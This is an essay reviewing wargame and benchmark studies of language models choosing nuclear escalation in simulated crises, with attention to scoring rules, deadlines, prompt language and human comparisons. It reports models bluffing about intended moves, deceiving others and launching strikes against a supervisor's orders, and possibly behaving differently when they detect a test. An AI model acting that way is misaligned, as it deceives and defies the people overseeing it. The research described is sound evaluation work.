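*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early game in which human players at RAND, an American research institute, commanded forces that included autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the systems' speed then led to unintended escalation. Some analysts fear an extreme version of this, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls "flash wars". One game cannot show how likely such escalation is, but it does show one way it could start, when a commander switches on autonomy to look determined and loses the chance to hold back. The RAND researchers recommended testing new weapons for their potential to escalate a conflict, and suggested learning from past cases in which autonomous systems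 attacked friendly forces or civilians.

### The first tests of language models

In 2024 researchers began to publish studies of games in which language models made the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model at a time play all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations chose among 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

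Every model escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5 ordered about one nuclear attack per game, or 0.2% of the nearly 600 actions its eight nations took. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, ordered about 20 nuclear attacks per game. In one case its stated reasoning ended, "We have it! Let's use it."

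The scoring affected which models looked dangerous. De-escalation counted as −2 points, posturing as 4, non-violent escalation as 12, violent escalation as 28 and nuclear escalation as 60. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points per nation per day and Llama 2 only 4.4, although Llama 2 sometimes used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 took many more non-violent steps, so its average score made it look more dangerous than Llama 2.

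*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national-security experts with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a simulated US crisis with China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams as advisers to an American president. Each model played the same two-move game separately, 80 times for each set-up. The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models' choices were less like the experts'.

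The models were more inclined than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon to select targets. Popular summaries tend to describe the models as more aggressive than the experts, which leaves out the first of these results. The models were poor imitations of a team of people. Their simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions.

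The experts' own behaviour is at least as relevant to autonomous weapons. The researchers told some teams before their first move that the AI weapon was very accurate and told others that it was not. They also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither accuracy nor training had a significant effect on the experts' choices. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but specialists advising a president should treat an unreliable weapon very differently from a reliable one.

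Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found that some made catastrophic choices and deceived others without being told to. Better reasoning did not prevent this, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

Second, small changes to the set-up had large effects. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before each move lowered its average escalation score by 57% and its nuclear actions to zero. Making its output less random lowered the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

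This is good evidence that users can influence a model, but weaker evidence that they can make it safe. The score rewarded only restraint, regardless of whether a nation achieved its goals, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. Instructions can also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the president's three priorities, which included avoiding escalation, it fired at Chinese vessels more often. The model may have given more weight to the first priority, which was to protect American lives.

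### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The best-known study of this kind is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

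On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its own intended move and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, described in words. Payne also gave each option a number, which the models were not shown, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and people. Moves at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that moved the action one to three options up the scale. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

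The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level. Each model has 14 results because its game against itself counts twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strikes on cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
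| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but accidents twice escalated its less severe choices to that level. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a game in which each side believed the other was about to strike first.

News reports focused on the 95% figure. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) referred to threats. The paper gives 95% both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. But its "tactical use" category covers every option from 450 up, including two, at 850 and 950, that are only threats. In its written reasoning in one game, Claude described the threat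 at 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a nuclear weapon went off may therefore be lower than 95%, though it was clearly high.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight, and the median of the highest rungs it reached rose from 175 to 900. It reached the "tactical use" level in one of six results without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time (six of the 2,002 ways to distribute nine such results among 14). The gap between Claude's 12 results at that level and GPT-5.2's nine could easily be luck.

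The deadline may not be the cause, because Payne did not play the same scenario with and without one. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. The first-strike prompt said that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another said that defeat would destroy the players' government and that they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

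The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The game treated all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a state could win by attacking the other's cities if the other did not also choose all-out war that turn. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they could learn from the results of each turn.

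This affects one of the study's most striking findings, that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding nearly always lost territory under these rules. A real government may give up territory to save its cities, but the game gave no points for keeping citizens alive.

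Some results are harder to attribute to the rules. With the same forces and scenario, GPT-5.2 playing against itself went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated quickly to threats against cities. The models also bluffed. Claude did roughly what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. If two governments relied on such models for advice, each might expect its threats to work and be surprised by the other's response.

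### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing AI models. It contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems for the American government. They varied which country had the main role and added extra sentences to some versions, which made 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

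In the escalation scenarios, a model recommended one of five actions to a named nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time. The study had no turns, opponents or points.

No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, at 1.9%. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and use made up 8% of the answers from ERNIE and 23% of those from GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often but also chose no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, so it makes little sense to rank the models from peaceful to warlike.

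The answers were also inconsistent. The five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a crisis. If five staff officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that advice. That officer might assume it is the model's usual recommendation, although most repetitions would have produced something milder.

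The country a model advised affected the share of nuclear options more than the wording did. Averaged over the models, that share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and suggesting a large nuclear strike raised the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

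The researchers avoid calling the differences between countries bias. North Korea and Pakistan do threaten early nuclear use, and in a sample of answers the models often referred to a state's real policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The differences could still mislead an analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next, because the answer would look the same whether the model was describing North Korean policy accurately or repeating what foreigners have written about it.

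Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Asked whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons, all eight models recommended against it at least 99% of the time.

### One model, three results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model advised the only nuclear-armed country in a ten-round contest over a fictional resource. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model chose only the last move. A nuclear launch was certain to win, and the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each of three situations (losing, level and winning) and four languages.

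GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Advise a country that can launch without any retaliation and is sure to win if it does | 93–100% of runs, depending on situation and language |
| Payne | Lead a superpower against a nuclear-armed rival over many turns | "Tactical use" level or higher in 64% of games |
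| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a real country | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would have about a 28% chance of using one at least once in a 16-turn game, roughly the average length in Payne's study. The rest probably comes from the set-ups, especially whether the enemy could hit back and whether escalation won the game. GPT-5.2 does not have a single rate of nuclear use that holds across set-ups.

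Touchent's main finding was that language could affect how often a model launched. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese and the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37% of runs. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

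Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may influence the models, but could not check this without access to their training data. If a defence ministry tests a model's safety in English, the results may not apply to officers who work in another language. The study tested models only in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, so it provides no evidence about models working in Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Urdu, Hebrew or Korean.

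### What a simulated launch proves

A model may treat the exercise as a story, and in many stories about nuclear crises someone moves to launch a weapon. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so the study presented the decision as a board game. Payne's prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Gemini's description of its own unpredictability as a tool therefore partly reflected the character in its instructions, although Payne found that the differences between models persisted whichever leader they played.

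Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. The models escalated anyway, but they may still have recognised the situation as artificial. If models behave differently when they detect an exercise, their restraint in the benchmark is no more reliable as evidence than their aggression in Payne's games.

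Prompts and menus can also force a decision. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game with a nuclear option whose designers meant to give the models only the rules. After running all 54 reported games, they noticed that two phrases in the prompt they had used gave advice on how to play, including to scout early with a drone. Jensen and colleagues tested their own menu by adding "none of the above" to a sample of prompts. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all subjects, they proposed 40 alternatives, often combining diplomacy with pressure, and only one involved nuclear weapons.

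People escalate in games too. In the Taiwan game, experts who acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time. Of those who de-escalated at first, 65% then turned aggressive, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. These rates are closer than warnings that AI is quick to escalate suggest. Games with human players, such as Lin-Greenberg's on drones, are also artificial.

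No humans played the scenarios in Payne's study, although Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, reported that the models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than humans in the same scenarios. Payne instead compared the models with history, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, though he notes that this may have been luck. The benchmark has no human answers either. There is older evidence that machines are readier to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear use rose when the American military replaced human players with computer models in early war games, according to work cited by Lamparth and colleagues, but those programs had little in common with language models.

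Together, the studies support the conclusion that current models can recommend nuclear threats or attacks under conditions that are easy to create, and that nobody can yet reliably predict from one test how a model will behave in another. Nazir and Imtiaz go further than the evidence when they write that Payne's research "proved" that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the unwritten norm against using nuclear weapons. In the benchmark, models almost never recommended nuclear use.

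### From player to adviser

No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. The simulations are still relevant to real policy because several of the same models, or closely related ones, could be used to advise leaders. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer at the American command in Europe who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks a model for ways to deter an attack. American planners reportedly already used Claude for advice in the war with Iran, through the Maven system. There is less public evidence about the use of language models in other nuclear-armed states' forces.

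When AI serves as an adviser, the benchmark's figures on threats are more worrying than Payne's simulated nuclear strikes. A general would probably notice if software recommended destroying a capital. A nuclear threat listed third among five reasonable-looking options is easier to accept, particularly given the automation bias found in experiments. The threat could then provoke the rival instead of deterring it, as most nuclear-level moves did in Payne's games.

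Simulations may also influence planners directly. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine a war-gaming program that finds a pre-emptive strike to be the best move in six of ten runs. The planners remember that number and let it influence their assessment of a real enemy. This is speculation, but the reaction to Payne's 95% shows how easily people can forget the conditions behind a figure. An officer who knew that the rules rewarded escalation would have much less reason to give the figure weight.

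Governments have shown interest in such tests. According to Rivera and colleagues, Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who worked on the trial, said the technology could be deployed "in the very near term". It is unclear whether the trial measured escalation. Later that year Scale AI announced a partnership with CSIS to explore language models in war games. Serving officers on fellowships at a research institution also checked some of the benchmark's scenarios. People close to the American armed forces therefore know about these methods, but the commands that use the models may not have applied them.

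A defence ministry could now, at low cost, run its own system, with its real instructions and documents, through thousands of invented crises in its own language and see how often the advice changes. These tests would not show how officers use the advice. Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation prompt made a model less escalatory, but nobody knows whether a staff under pressure would keep the prompt or delete it after the first answer that seemed too cautious. To find out how advice affects decisions, researchers would have to give similar teams of officers the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, and secretly make some of the advice too aggressive. None of these studies did that, and Jensen and colleagues name the effect of models on human decisions as a subject for future research.
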